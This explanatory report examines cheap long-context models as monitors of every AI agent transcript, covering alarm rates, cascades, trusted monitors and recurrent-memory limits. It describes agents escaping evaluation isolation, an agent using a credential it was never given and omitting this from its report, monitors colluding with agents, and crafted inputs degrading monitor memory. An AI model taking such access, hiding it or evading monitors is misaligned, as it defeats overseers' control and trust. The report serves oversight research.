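# Cheap long-context models as always-on monitors of AI agent transcripts

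## What it means to monitor every agent transcript

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps by calling tools. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command. Each run produces a transcript, the full log of instructions, messages, tool calls and tool outputs, sometimes with the agent's written reasoning. A monitor is a separate model that reads a transcript and scores how likely it is to contain harmful or unauthorised behaviour. Developers run monitors because agents now work with source code, servers and credentials. An agent can misuse that access if it goes too far in completing its task, makes a mistake, follows instructions an attacker has planted in something it reads, or pursues a goal of its own.

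People cannot do this reading themselves. A single transcript can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for analysing agents. A token is the unit of text a model reads, a little less than a word in ordinary English, so 300,000 tokens is about the length of two or three novels. Strong models can read that much, but they cost enough that developers are tempted to check only some runs.

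Leaving some runs unmonitored can have serious consequences. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. Its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers do not disclose what share of their internal agent activity they monitor, so it is hard to know how large such gaps are elsewhere.

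Always-on monitoring means checking every run, or every action, instead of a sample. The proposal is to give that job to a cheap, less capable model.

### One run and its score

Suppose a user tells an agent that last night's backup failed, and asks it to find out why and get the backup running. An invented transcript, cut to its essentials, might go like this:

| Step | Tool call | Output |
|---|---|---|
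| 1 | Open the log of last night's backup | "Upload refused: access token expired" |
| 2 | Open the backup settings | The expired token, with a comment: "for renewals, ask the infrastructure team" |
| 3 | Search the server's settings files for other access tokens | One match, belonging to the release system |
| 4 | Put the release system's token into the backup settings | File saved |
| 5 | Start the backup | "Completed, 212 GB uploaded" |

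The agent then tells the user, truthfully, that a token had expired and that the backup works again. It does not mention that the backup now runs on a credential that nobody gave the agent for that purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real case, in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching through settings for other tokens instead of asking.

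Most of these calls would look routine in isolation. The evidence against the agent is the link between step 4 and a comment it read at step 2, and in a real run hundreds of steps might separate the two.

*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) defines the monitor's job formally. The transcript $\mathcal{T}$ of an agent's run is the sequence $a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_n, o_n$, where $a_i$ is the agent's $i$-th tool call and $o_i$ is the output it returned. The monitor $M$ receives the user's task $x$ and a view $\mathcal{T}'$ of the transcript, which may have parts removed, and returns a suspicion score $s = M(x, \mathcal{T}')$.

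Many monitors write out their reasoning before giving a score. A single-pass monitor reads the transcript once and returns a probability without writing anything. Ferrao and Kumar (2026), in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, built single-pass monitors called Gleipnir. The input is an instruction that describes harmful behaviour, followed by the transcript. The score is the probability that the model's next token is 1 (harmful) relative to 0 (benign). For the backup run, it might be 0.8.

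All of this assumes that the transcript fits into the monitor's context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, but often it does not. The test suite that Ferrao and Kumar use leaves out every transcript above 28,000 tokens because some of the models its makers compared had 32,000-token windows. That rule removed 650 of 1,500 transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of agents with a covert harmful side task. Scores on this suite therefore apply to short runs, and transcripts beyond 500,000 tokens need separate experiments.

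### From scores to alarms

A developer chooses a threshold score, and the monitor flags every run that scores above it. Recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Some papers report the miss rate instead of recall. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines it as the share of harmful cases that the monitor misses, which equals one minus recall.

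Ben-Levi and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless runs. They choose an acceptable false-positive rate, say 5%, find the score that only 5% of harmless runs exceed, and measure recall at that threshold. Deployment works in much the same way, since a company has plenty of ordinary transcripts and few confirmed bad ones.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a single recall figure means little without the false-positive rate beside it. To compare monitors across a range of thresholds, Ferrao and Kumar use pAUROC@20, a monitor's average recall over false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. With $\text{TPR}(u)$ for the recall at false-positive rate $u$,

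$$\text{pAUROC@20} = \frac{1}{0.2}\int_0^{0.2} \text{TPR}(u)\,du.$$

A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that rates runs at random flags harmful and harmless runs at the same rate, so its recall equals $u$ and the formula gives 0.1.

The measure is convenient but generous, because few developers could tolerate a false-positive rate anywhere near 20%. It can also rank monitors differently from how they would rank at the lower rates developers would accept. In Ferrao and Kumar's comparison, a model called Drex Max scores slightly higher than an early version of Gleipnir (0.830 versus 0.821), but at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches 57% of the harmful runs, while the early Gleipnir catches 71%.

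### Why most alarms are false

The larger of the two released Gleipnir monitors, with 27 billion parameters, has a recall of 87% at a false-positive rate of 1%. At those rates, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be real on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs. Harmful runs are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. If a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs and 100 of them are harmful, the monitor flags 87 of the harmful runs and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. About 0.9% of the 10,086 alarms are real.

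At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 42 working weeks to go through them. Better recall would hardly help, since a monitor that caught all 100 would still be wrong in 99 alarms out of 100. Only the false-positive rate moves the figure much:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real, at 87% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
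| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

The lower rows make the monitor look better than it would be in practice, because a threshold strict enough to reach those false positive rates would also reduce recall. These benchmarks don't show by how much. Ferrao and Kumar report no results for false positive rates below 1%, and note that the test sets contain too few harmless transcripts to measure rarer errors.

Computer security had this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, about twenty of which come from two break-ins. Even a detector that never missed a break-in would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit what such a system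 can do, because staff who see mostly false alarms learn to ignore every alarm. No experiments on security staff existed, so Axelsson based the claim about their behavior on studies of operators in power stations and similar plants.

Alarms do not have to go straight to a person, though. In the million-run example, harmful runs make up one in 10,000 of all runs but about one in 116 of those the monitor flagged. A slower, more expensive monitor can reread the 1% of runs that were flagged. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a cheap monitor reads everything and passes suspicious cases to more expensive monitors and then to people. Later stages can clear away false alarms, but they never receive the 13 harmful runs that the cheap monitor missed. The first stage therefore needs high recall more than it needs a low rate of false alarms.

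### When the monitor reads

Some monitors review transcripts of actions that agents have already carried out, and human reviewers judge what the monitors flag. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the policy institute GovAI, describes this as the arrangement AI companies use for their internal agents. Other monitors check each action before it runs and can block it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has such a monitor in its auto mode, which is now the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

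How much the delay matters depends on the harm. *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors*, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, gives the example of a backdoor that an agent hides in code. If a reviewer finds it before anyone exploits it, late review works as well as blocking. But if a model copies its own weights out of the company, nobody can get them back. In the backup example, someone who reads the alarm the next morning can withdraw the borrowed token with little harm done. If the agent had posted the token on a public website, the next morning might be too late.

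Checking each action before it runs takes more time and compute, because the agent has to wait for every verdict and the monitor has to judge each action separately instead of reading a long run in one go. False positives also accumulate over a run. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action for its checker, which means two wrongful blocks on average in a run with 500 checked actions. To soften the effect, Anthropic returns the refusal to the agent, which can look for another way, and stops for a human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. Anyone comparing monitors therefore has to specify whether the error rates are per action or per run.

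### What the monitor sees

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but a monitor may not have access to it. In the backup run, the agent might have written before step 4, "This token belongs to the release system, but it should work." A monitor that could read that line would hardly need to infer anything. An action-only monitor has to reach the same conclusion from the tool calls and their outputs.

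In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read an agent's reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the gain to cases where the agent reveals a hidden task in its reasoning but leaves no matching evidence in its tool calls. The paper still shows its main monitors only the agent's actions, because reasoning may be unavailable or may misrepresent why the agent acted. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, supports this caution. It reports that the model's reasoning gives monitors less information than the reasoning of earlier models did.

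Anthropic's checker receives even less text, only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. The company removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve its actions, and removes tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. In its tests, putting both back made the checker worse at catching overeager actions. But in the backup example, the comment about the infrastructure team is in a tool output, so this checker would have to object to the borrowed token without knowing that the proper route was written down. Shorter input is also cheaper to process, so monitors said to cover "everything" can read quite different amounts of text.

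### A weaker model on purpose

Two reasons to use a small model as the monitor are price and trust. If an agent is capable enough to work against its developer, an equally capable monitor might be too, and this is most worrying when the monitor is a copy of the agent. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) defines collusion as a monitor recognising misbehaviour and reporting it as acceptable. A less capable model from a different source is less likely to collude with the agent. A trusted monitor is one that its users judge unlikely to help the agent misbehave, usually because it is less capable. The idea comes from research on AI control, which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues introduced in 2023. AI control is the study of how to use an agent safely even if it tries to cause harm.

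This kind of trust rests on judgement rather than measurement. Ben-Levi and colleagues assume that their monitor is aligned and reliable. A small model also isn't always independent of large ones. Gleipnir learned its verdicts by imitating Kimi K3, a much larger model, and could plausibly have picked up that model's blind spots.

AI companies have so far tended to favour more capable monitors because stronger models judge better. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes internal monitoring by a frontier model, in some deployments at its highest reasoning setting, where the developer lists collusion as a recognised risk. OpenAI found that stronger models were generally better monitors when it had many different models watch the same agent. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) finds the same in the narrower task of telling an agent that cheats on the test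 of its work from one that honestly fails. A larger capability gap, the difference in ability between agent and monitor, therefore makes the monitor easier to trust but worse at judging the agent.

A weak monitor does not have to match a strong one to be worth having. A flawless monitor that read a random 1% of the million runs would catch one of the 100 harmful ones on average, while the cheap monitor that read them all caught 87. But that 87 comes from a benchmark of short transcripts, and getting a similar result in practice depends on three things. First, reading everything has to be cheap enough that nobody is tempted to go back to sampling. Second, a weak model must recognise harm in the work of a stronger one. Third, the monitor must retain information across long transcripts. In a run of 300,000 tokens, it needs some trace of the comment at step 2 when it reaches step 4, and many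 of the models that read long inputs most cheaply do so by keeping only a compressed record of what they have read.

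## How long-context models keep memory cheap

The Transformer, the standard design for language models since 2017, keeps a record of every token it has read. Long inputs therefore require a lot of computing time and memory. The designs of 2026 that need less of these replace the record or shrink it.

### Full attention and its cache

A Transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it. For token $t$ the layer computes three lists of numbers: a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. The key works like a label, the value is the content filed under that label, and the query is a search term. The layer compares the query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1 (a step called softmax), and outputs the weighted average of the values:

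$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. This is full attention, and it lets a monitor at step 4 of the backup run look up the comment from step 2 directly, however many steps lie in between.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. A 28,000-token transcript, the longest that Ferrao and Kumar's test suite allows, takes about 390 million comparisons per head. A 300,000-token transcript takes 45 billion, 115 times the work for 11 times the text. Amin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* that faster software such as FlashAttention shortens the running time but doesn't remove the quadratic growth.

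Memory grows more slowly, in proportion to length. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as new text arrives, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them. This store is the key-value cache, and every token adds the same amount to it:

$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}.$$

The factor of 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. Suppose a model has 64 full-attention layers, each with 8 key-value heads of width 128, and stores each number in two bytes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, calls this head layout and precision a common configuration. Each token adds 262,144 bytes, so a single million-token transcript takes about 262 GB, on top of the model's weights. The NVIDIA B200 GPU on which Ferrao and Kumar ran Gleipnir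 has less than 200 GB of memory.

### A state that never grows

Linear attention leaves out the softmax. Without it, a layer can do the same sum in a different order, and it no longer needs the individual keys and values. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Triadic Linear Attention*, write the update and the reading as

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t = \sum_{s \le t} (q_t^\top k_s)\, v_s.$$

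The product $k_t v_t^\top$ is a matrix containing every entry of the key multiplied by every entry of the value. The layer adds this matrix to its recurrent state $S$ and can then discard the key and the value. As the sum on the right shows, the output is still a mixture of all earlier values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. But $S$ has $d^2$ entries no matter how many tokens the layer has processed.

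In a comparison of 400-million-parameter models by Sieberling and colleagues, the recurrent states of the whole model take 6.3 MB, while the cache of a similar Transformer takes 12.6 MB per thousand tokens. The cache is larger from about 500 tokens on, and at 300,000 tokens it is 600 times as large.

The backup run can show one update in small numbers. Suppose a head has keys with two entries and uses (1, 0) for "the credential in the backup settings" and (0, 1) for "whom to ask about renewals". Real keys often have 128 entries or more, and training decides what they stand for, so nobody could label them this neatly. At step 2 the head files the expired credential as the value (2, 1) and the infrastructure team as the value (0, 3):

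$$S = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The query (1, 0) now returns (2, 1), the expired credential, and the query (0, 1) returns (0, 3), the infrastructure team. Both answers are exact because the two keys are at right angles. When keys overlap, a query returns a mixture of the stored values. A state with $d$ rows can hold at most $d$ keys that are all at right angles to each other.

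At step 4 the agent puts the release system's credential into the settings. The head has to store a new value, say (4, 0), under a key it has already used. Plain linear attention adds the new value to the one already stored. The first row becomes (6, 1), and a query for the credential returns a mix of the old and new values that matches neither.

### Decay, selection and correction

Old entries fade because the layer multiplies the whole state by a decay factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, before each write. Newer models compute this factor from the current token. At a constant factor of 0.9999 per token, 37% of an entry is left after 10,000 tokens and 0.005% after 100,000. To carry the renewal comment across a long log, a layer has to keep the factor almost exactly at 1 for most of the tokens it reads.

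Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a state-space model, in 2023. Earlier state-space models applied the same update to every token, but in Mamba the token's content affects how much of the old state fades and how much the layer writes. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, puts Mamba and related models into one form, $S_t = G_t \odot S_{t-1} + U_t$, where $G_t$ scales the old entries and $U_t$ is the new material. For Mamba, $G_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$ and $U_t = \Delta_t B_t \otimes x_t$, where $x_t$ is the token's content, $B_t$ serves as the key, and $A$ holds negative numbers set during training. The model computes the step size $\Delta_t$ from the token. A step size near zero leaves the old state almost unchanged and adds almost nothing, while a large one makes old content fade and gives the new token a large weight. In principle, this selective updating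 suits agent logs well, because a layer could keep its state nearly unchanged through a thousand lines of progress messages and store the one line with an error, though whether it does so depends on what training rewarded.

Neither method deals with a key that comes up twice. The delta rule does. It first reads what the state already holds under the key, and then writes only the difference between that and the new value. Gated DeltaNet combines this rule with decay. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the steps as

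$$\tilde{S} = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad e_t = v_t - \tilde{S}^\top k_t, \qquad S_t = \tilde{S} + \beta_t k_t e_t^\top.$$

The write strength $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and the model computes it from the current token, as it does $\alpha_t$. In the example, take a decay of 0.9 and a write strength at its upper limit of 1. Decay turns the first row of the state from (2, 1) into (1.8, 0.9). The error is (4, 0) − (1.8, 0.9) = (2.2, −0.9), and adding it to the row gives exactly (4, 0). The four update rules leave the head with these answers after step 4:

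| Update rule | Query for the credential | Query for renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Add only | (6, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Decay of 0.9, then add | (5.8, 0.9) | (0, 2.7) |
| Delta rule | (4, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Gated DeltaNet | (4, 0) | (0, 2.7) |

The delta rule keeps the clearest record of the current settings, but a monitor also needs evidence that the credential changed, and this head has just erased the old one. A real model has many heads and layers, and some of them could record the change under another key, but the delta rule doesn't guarantee that they will.

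### Hybrid models

No state of fixed size can reproduce every earlier token exactly, so many developers build hybrid models, which keep full attention in some layers and only a recurrent state in the others. Both Gleipnir monitors run on hybrids. Gated DeltaNet layers make up 24 of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-4B and 48 of the 64 in Qwen3.8-27B, as Ferrao and Kumar note. The layers come in groups of four, with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer.

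In the memory sum above, converting 48 of the 64 layers leaves 16 with a cache, which cuts the total at a million tokens from 262 GB to about 66 GB. The other 48 layers store only their states. With the dimensions on Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-27B, each of these layers has 48 heads, each with a 128-by-128 matrix. Together, the matrices have about 38 million entries and take up about 150 MB at four bytes per number, at any length. The card also lists 4 key-value heads of width 256, which store as much as 8 heads of width 128, so this monitor's actual cache is about 66 GB at two bytes per number. Qwen3.5-4B has half as many full-attention layers and needs about 33 GB.

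A model seems to lose little general ability by giving up most of its full attention. The Qwen team trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks, while the version with full attention throughout averaged 49.9%. The hybrid scored higher on every benchmark except one coding test. But these benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code with mostly short inputs, so they are weak evidence about memory for a long log.

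The ratio of three recurrent layers to one attention layer is a compromise. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training Qwen3.5, an even split wastes cache and a ratio of seven to one loses recall. The guide also reports that removing the recurrent layers multiplies the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82. The comparison is uneven because there are three times as many recurrent layers, but it suggests that these layers do much more than save memory.

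The same pattern runs through the Qwen3.5 family, from a 24-layer model with 0.8 billion parameters, listed in *dQwen3.5* (2026), to a 60-layer model with 397 billion, listed in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Other developers have made similar choices:

| Open model | Layers with a memory of fixed size | Layers with a growing cache |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated DeltaNet, 3 in 4 | Sparse attention, 1 in 4 |
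| Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention, 69 of 93 | Full attention, 24 of 93 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi Delta Attention, 69 of 93 | Sparse attention, 24 of 93 |
| Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra | Mamba | Full attention |
| OLMo 3 | Attention to the last 4,096 tokens, 3 in 4 | Full attention, 1 in 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Attention to recent tokens only, 2 of 40 | Sparse attention over a compressed cache, 38 of 40 |

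The Kimi counts come from Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, and the OLMo pattern comes from *ArchSpace* (2026). Kimi Delta Attention is a delta rule with a separate decay factor for each channel of the state. The developers of SGLang, software for running language models, estimate that a million tokens would take about 105 GB on each GPU if all 93 layers of Kimi K3 used the compressed cache that its attention layers use. With 24 such layers, the cache takes about 27 GB.

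NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra models have 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, respectively (*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026); *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026)). NVIDIA reports that Super processes up to 7.5 times as many tokens per second as Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen3.5-122B is a hybrid too, so the hybrid layout alone can't explain the gap. Super also has the advantage of drafting several tokens ahead when it writes, but that wouldn't help a single-pass monitor.

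### Cutting down what attention stores

Even in a hybrid model, the attention layers use nearly all the memory on a long input. Sparse attention reduces their computation by having each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. The simplest version is a sliding window, as in OLMo 3, where most layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. Information from older tokens has to reach those layers through other layers.

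Other models learn which parts of the context to attend to. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a small component called an indexer averages keys over blocks of four tokens and scores every block against the current query. It passes the 512 highest-scoring blocks, about 2,000 tokens, to ordinary attention. At a million tokens, this makes the attention step 7.6 times faster when the model processes input and 4.9 times faster when it generates output. This saves computation but not memory, because the model must keep every block in case it matters for a later query. The indexer's own computation still grows quadratically with context length, though it is smaller than that of full attention.

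DeepSeek's models also shrink the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of layer that alternate. One kind merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, then selects among the merged entries. The other merges many more tokens at a time and skips the selection. A window of recent tokens stays uncompressed. At a million tokens, the whole cache is about 2% of the size of the cache for the common configuration in the memory calculation.

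The successor model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), shrinks the cache further by sharing one cache across several layers and storing each number in four bits. The part of the cache that grows with context takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.9 GB for a million tokens. Writing one more token takes only a quarter more computation at a million tokens of context than at 4,000. The model uses only 8 billion of its 552 billion main parameters for each token it reads, which suits a monitor because monitors mostly read. But hosting it still takes a lot of memory, since all 552 billion have to be loaded.

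Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, works on any cache. In the 64-layer example, using one byte per number would halve the 262 GB, and using four bits would reduce it to 66 GB, the same as converting three quarters of the layers. Doing both would leave 16 GB. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with the four-bit cache and found only a marginal loss. Low precision can hurt small models more, although the evidence from monitors concerns calculations rather than caches. When Ferrao and Kumar ran most of Gleipnir's arithmetic in four and eight bits, the 27-billion-parameter monitor's performance did not drop, but the 4-billion-parameter monitor lost 0.053 pAUROC@20 on their test suite. Further training recovered only part of that loss.

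Cache trimming drops whole tokens. *TokenGate* (2026) adds a learned gate to an early layer of a model, which passes only the tokens it keeps to the layers above. In a Qwen3.5 hybrid, the upper attention layers therefore have a shorter cache, and the upper recurrent layers build their states only from the kept tokens. Ferrao and Kumar consider this kind of pruning the most promising way to make their monitors even cheaper. But if the gate drops the comment about renewals, the upper layers have only whatever trace of it the first layers mixed into the remaining tokens, so the monitor could miss it.

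### Logs with no fixed end

A recurrent state has its clearest advantage on an agent's log, which keeps growing while the agent works. Under full attention, each new token takes more compute than the last because there are more keys to compare it with. The cache grows until the memory or the context window is full, and then the operator has to cut something. In a recurrent layer, the millionth token takes the same compute as the tenth. A monitor can also save the state after one action and resume from it at the next, without rereading the earlier text.

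Hybrids have only part of this advantage. If Qwen3.8-27B monitors 1,000 running agents, each with a 300,000-token transcript, the recurrent states take about 150 GB in total and the caches of the 16 attention layers take about 20 TB. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes a second kind of hybrid, which combines recurrent layers with sliding windows instead of full attention. Its memory stays constant at any length, but it can look up tokens exactly only within the window.

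Log-linear attention is a compromise between full attention and linear attention. It keeps several recurrent states, with more detailed ones for recent text and coarser ones for older text. The number of states grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so a million tokens need about 20. The version that Amin and colleagues improve has so far been tested only on small models and short sequences, so it is a research direction rather than something a company could use as a monitor.

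A monitor that reads a finished transcript once has an easier task, because it can skip some computation and discard everything after giving its score. Gleipnir needs an output only at the last token, so Ferrao and Kumar compute the final layer's attention for that token alone. The compute for that layer then grows in proportion to input length, and as a result the 4-billion-parameter monitor gives its score 10% sooner on a million-token input.

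### Accepted length and usable length

Developers call a model "long-context" because it accepts long inputs, which doesn't guarantee that it uses them well. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-4B lists a context length of 262,144 tokens as standard and up to 1,010,000 with an extension.

The Qwen team's own results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next differ widely between two long-context tests. On RULER, which mostly tests finding planted facts, the model still scores 90 on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. The harder MRCR test hides eight near-identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to one of them. Its MRCR score is 97 at 128,000 tokens and 94 at 256,000, then drops to 31 at 512,000 and 21 at a million. Sparse attention doesn't cause the drop, since using it in place of full attention in every fourth layer slightly raises the score at a million tokens,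 to 26. The cause may be the length of the training texts, because the later training that introduced sparse attention used sequences of 256,000 tokens. The recurrent layers could also contribute, but this comparison can't test that because every version has them.

MRCR resembles a monitor's task when a log mentions several credentials and the monitor has to identify which one the agent had permission to use. A transcript of 300,000 tokens is longer than the standard context length of both models behind Gleipnir, so a developer would need to test either model at that length before using it on such a transcript.

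## What a fixed-size memory loses, in theory and in recall tests

When a later step depends on an earlier line of the transcript, a recurrent layer's state must already hold the information needed from that line. A simple count gives the minimum size of the state.

### Counting histories

A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values. Suppose a log pairs $n$ servers with credentials, and each credential is one of $V$ possibilities. There are $V^n$ such logs. If $V^n$ is larger than $2^b$, at least two different logs leave the layer in exactly the same state. From then on it treats them alike, so for any server on which they differ, its answer is wrong for at least one of them. To recall every fact exactly, whatever the log contains, the layer needs

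$$2^b \ge V^n, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b \ge n \log_2 V.$$

Storing one fact with 32,000 possible values takes about 15 bits, so storing 1,000 such facts takes about 15,000 bits. This minimum applies to any update rule, because it doesn't depend on how the layer writes to its state.

In *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention* (2025), Zhan, Zhao and colleagues apply the count to a task they call joint recall, in which the value depends on a context as well as a key. For instance, people pay in dollars in the United States and in pounds in the United Kingdom. Permissions also depend on context. The release system's credential belongs on the release server but not in the backup settings. With 12 credentials and 20 servers, a table of which credentials are allowed on which servers has 240 entries.

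A $b$-bit memory has at most $2^b$ possible states, and the model's answers from each state make up one complete table. The model can therefore get at most $2^b$ of the $V^n$ possible tables entirely right. If every table is equally likely, the chance of an error is at least $1 - 2^b/V^n$. If the state is ten bits too small, the model gets at least 99.9% of tables wrong, though perhaps by a single entry each. The proof assumes that the table's values are random and independent, that the test asks for the whole table, and that the model can access the past only through its state.

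A model that may get some facts wrong needs less memory, and the impossibility theorem of Zhou covers that case. A state of $q$ bits can carry at most $q$ bits of information about the values. Recalling one value with accuracy $1-\varepsilon$ takes at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1$ bits. Since the values are random and independent, these requirements add up, and the number of facts the model can recall is at most

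$$n \le \frac{q}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1}.$$

The theorem assumes that the model reads in order and stores numbers at finite precision. For yes-or-no facts the denominator is negative and the formula gives no limit.

A model with a fixed memory can't have recall that grows in proportion to the length of the text, however much it computes per token. Zhou presents this as a three-way trade-off between fixed memory, proportional recall and a fixed amount of work per token, but the proof doesn't use the limit on work. That limit matters only for Zhou's way around the theorem, a model that keeps a small summary and rereads the whole text for each question. The text on disk doesn't count as memory there. A monitor of finished transcripts could do the same, but it would have to reread the log for every question.

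These limits are very loose for real monitors. The recurrent states of Qwen3.8-27B, the model under the larger Gleipnir monitor, take about 150 MB, or 1.2 billion bits. A 300,000-token transcript contains at most 6 million bits, even if each token is one of a million possibilities. By the counting argument alone, the states could hold 200 exact copies of the transcript. For a tiny two-layer Mamba, the formula gives a limit of 18,724 facts, but in Zhou's experiments the trained model reliably recalled only one. The limits that matter in practice must therefore come from how recurrent layers store information and what training teaches them to store.

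### A permission at step 3 and a payment at step 4,000

The count still helps sort a monitor's questions by how much memory they need. The sizes below are inferred from the argument above, not measured on monitors.

| Question for the monitor | What it must keep | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agent ever switched off logging? | One yes or no | 1 bit |
| How much has it paid out so far? | One running total | 32 bits, for totals up to 42.9 million euros in cents |
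| Did anyone permit this payment? | Every permission so far | Grows with the number of permissions |
| Did this password come from a file the agent had no reason to open? | Every password in such files | Grows with the number of passwords |

The first two are easy because the monitor has the question before it starts reading. It can add each payment to the total and discard the payment.

Suppose an agent handles invoices for a company. At step 3 it opens a list of 300 approved suppliers, each with an account number and a spending limit. At step 4,000 it pays 3,900 euros into an account. The payment is fine if the account is on the list and its limit is high enough, but if one digit of the account number differs, the money may be going to a stranger. When the monitor reads the list, it can't predict which entries will matter, or whether any will. A record that the agent "opened the supplier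 list" takes almost no space, but the monitor can't use it to check the payment.

At 12 tokens per supplier, the whole list is 3,600 tokens, which is tiny compared with the billion bits in the state. Keeping the list intact is harder than storing it. At 75 tokens per step, about 300,000 tokens separate the list from the payment. An entry keeps half its strength over that distance only if the decay factor averages 0.9999977 per token. Every later write to the state can also disturb the entry.

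### How stored items interfere

That disturbance follows directly from the way linear attention reads its state. After $n$ writes the state is the sum of all the products $k_i v_i^\top$. Reading it with the key of item $j$, with all keys scaled to length 1, gives

$$S^\top k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} (k_i^\top k_j)\, v_i.$$

The layer retrieves the correct value plus every other stored value, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the query. Suppose the credential in the backup settings has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 1), and the credential in the release settings has the similar key (0.8, 0.6) and the value (4, 0). The keys overlap by 0.8, so a query for the backup credential returns (2, 1) + 0.8 × (4, 0) = (5.2, 1), which is closer to the release credential's value than to the backup credential's.

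When a state with $d$ rows stores more than $d$ items, some of their keys must overlap, but as Sieberling and colleagues point out, recall worsens only gradually. Unrelated keys overlap very little, typically by about 0.09 for two random directions in 128 dimensions. With 400 other items in the state, their contributions add up to noise 1.8 times as large as the value being recalled. But the noise is spread over 128 dimensions, and the model only has to pick the right token from its vocabulary. By a rough calculation, the correct token scores 1 and the highest-scoring of 32,000 wrong ones scores about 0.7, so the model still gets the answer right.

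Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found that trained Mamba models recall facts in essentially this way, by turning tokens into compact codes that overlap little. They derived that the required state size grows in proportion to the number of facts and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and proved that slower growth would not be enough. This holds for typical inputs, where the unwanted shares partly cancel. To guarantee recall on every input, their construction needs a state that grows with the square of the number of facts. The difference suggests that crafted inputs can degrade a recurrent memory more than ordinary text does.

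### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

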